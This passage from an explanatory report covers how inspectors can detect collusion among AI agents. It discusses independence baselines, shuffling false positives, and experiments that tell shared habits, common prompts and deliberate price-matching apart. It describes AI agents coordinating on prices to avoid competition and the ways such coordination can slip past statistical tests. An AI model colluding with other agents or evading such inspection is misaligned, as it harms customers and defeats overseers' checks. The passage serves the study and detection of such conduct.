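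The choice of baseline could reverse the result. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and corrected only for steady trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy between pairs and the theory-of-mind groups did not. With the simulated agents as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the simulated agents because they show how agents behave when they follow the feedback without coordinating. This is sensible, but an inspector could hardly accuse a particular group based on a test this sensitive to its settings.

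### Comparing agents with an independent pair

When there are no messages to log, an inspector has to compare the agents' joint behavior with that of independent agents. The hard part is working out what independent agents would have done.

Suppose half of a supplier's sheets are clear and half are confusing, and each copy gets the units right on 90 percent of the clear sheets and 10 percent of the confusing ones. Two independent copies would agree on 82 percent of sheets, because they tend to get the same sheets right and the same sheets wrong. The chance of agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on a clear sheet, and the same on a confusing one. An inspector who knew only that each copy is right half the time overall might expect them to agree on 50 percent of sheets. The inspector therefore has to run each copy many times on each sheet and calculate the expected agreement sheet by sheet.

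*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) found this pattern in practice. It gave 20 prompts to eight AI classifiers 100 times each. Across prompts, the correlation between two classifiers' answers reached 0.69. Within a single prompt, it stayed between −0.10 and 0.15, and only one of the 20 prompts showed significant dependence, which is the number expected by chance.

Assuming that copies choose independently can sometimes predict how whole groups behave too. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, found that the behaviour of pairs predicted, to within a median of 2 percentage points, how often groups of up to 16 copies would coordinate. Larger groups mostly coordinated more often than predicted, and groups that mixed models coordinated less.

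Shuffling can also produce false positives. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) analysed edits that agents had made to a German-language wiki, and its initial test wrongly found strong evidence of coordination (p of about 0.0005). The researchers had used the agents' true identities to select which pairs of edits to test, so no shuffled version could have scored higher than the real data.

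### Habit, instructions or intent

Even a perfect independence test can't tell an inspector whether agents meant to match. Suppose A and B are copies of one model that set cable prices for rival suppliers. Each quotes 5 euros a metre in 80 percent of runs and 4.80 in the rest, so they match 68 percent of the time. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model has a habit of choosing round numbers.
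- Both suppliers bought the same prompt, which recommends 5 euros.
- Each agent reasons that its rival will probably quote 5 euros, and does the same.

The statistics are identical in all three cases. Once the prompts are fixed, each copy makes its own random choice, so their answers are independent even if both are trying to match. If a test found dependence between the answers with the prompts fixed, that would point to a hidden channel or some other shared signal, but finding no dependence would not rule out deliberate coordination.

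*Great Minds Think Alike* shows that common instructions can improve teamwork without any messages during the task. The instructions are rules written in advance, and each agent's prompt includes the relevant ones. An inspector who looked only at the agents' actions might think they were predicting each other.

The agents' reasoning can help an inspector because it may mention a rival or a shared rule, but it can also exaggerate the effect of coordination. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, when agents were rewarded for matching, the share of reasoning texts about anticipating a partner or finding an obvious choice rose by 68 percentage points, while agreement rose by 14 points.

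Changing one agent and running it again is more informative:

| Change to A | Shared habit | Common prompt | Deliberate matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different model | Fewer matches | Little change if the prompt is clear | Probably fewer matches |
| Remove the recommended price | Little change | Fewer matches | Little change |
| Remove the reason to match | Little change | Little change | Fewer matches |

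These are likely results, and a real agent's choices may have several causes at once. Changing only the model is a weak test, because in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment different models matched less often whether or not they had a reason to match. Removing the reward separated habit from intent much better.

An inspector may learn less than expected by changing what A believes about B. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy instead of just another language model, agreement rose by only 1.7 points when they had to match and fell by 2 points when they had to differ, although the models did reason differently about who the partner was. If A still quotes 5 euros after the inspector tells it that B runs on another model, A may expect any model to choose a round number.

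With A's model and prompt, the inspector can test A without access to B, because nothing passes between the agents. Suppose A stops quoting 5 euros when told that it has no competitor. This would show that A's price depended on what it expected a rival to do, but an honest seller's price depends on that too. To find out whether A was avoiding competition, the inspector would also have to tell A that the rival had cut its price to 4.80 euros, and see whether A tried to undercut the rival.
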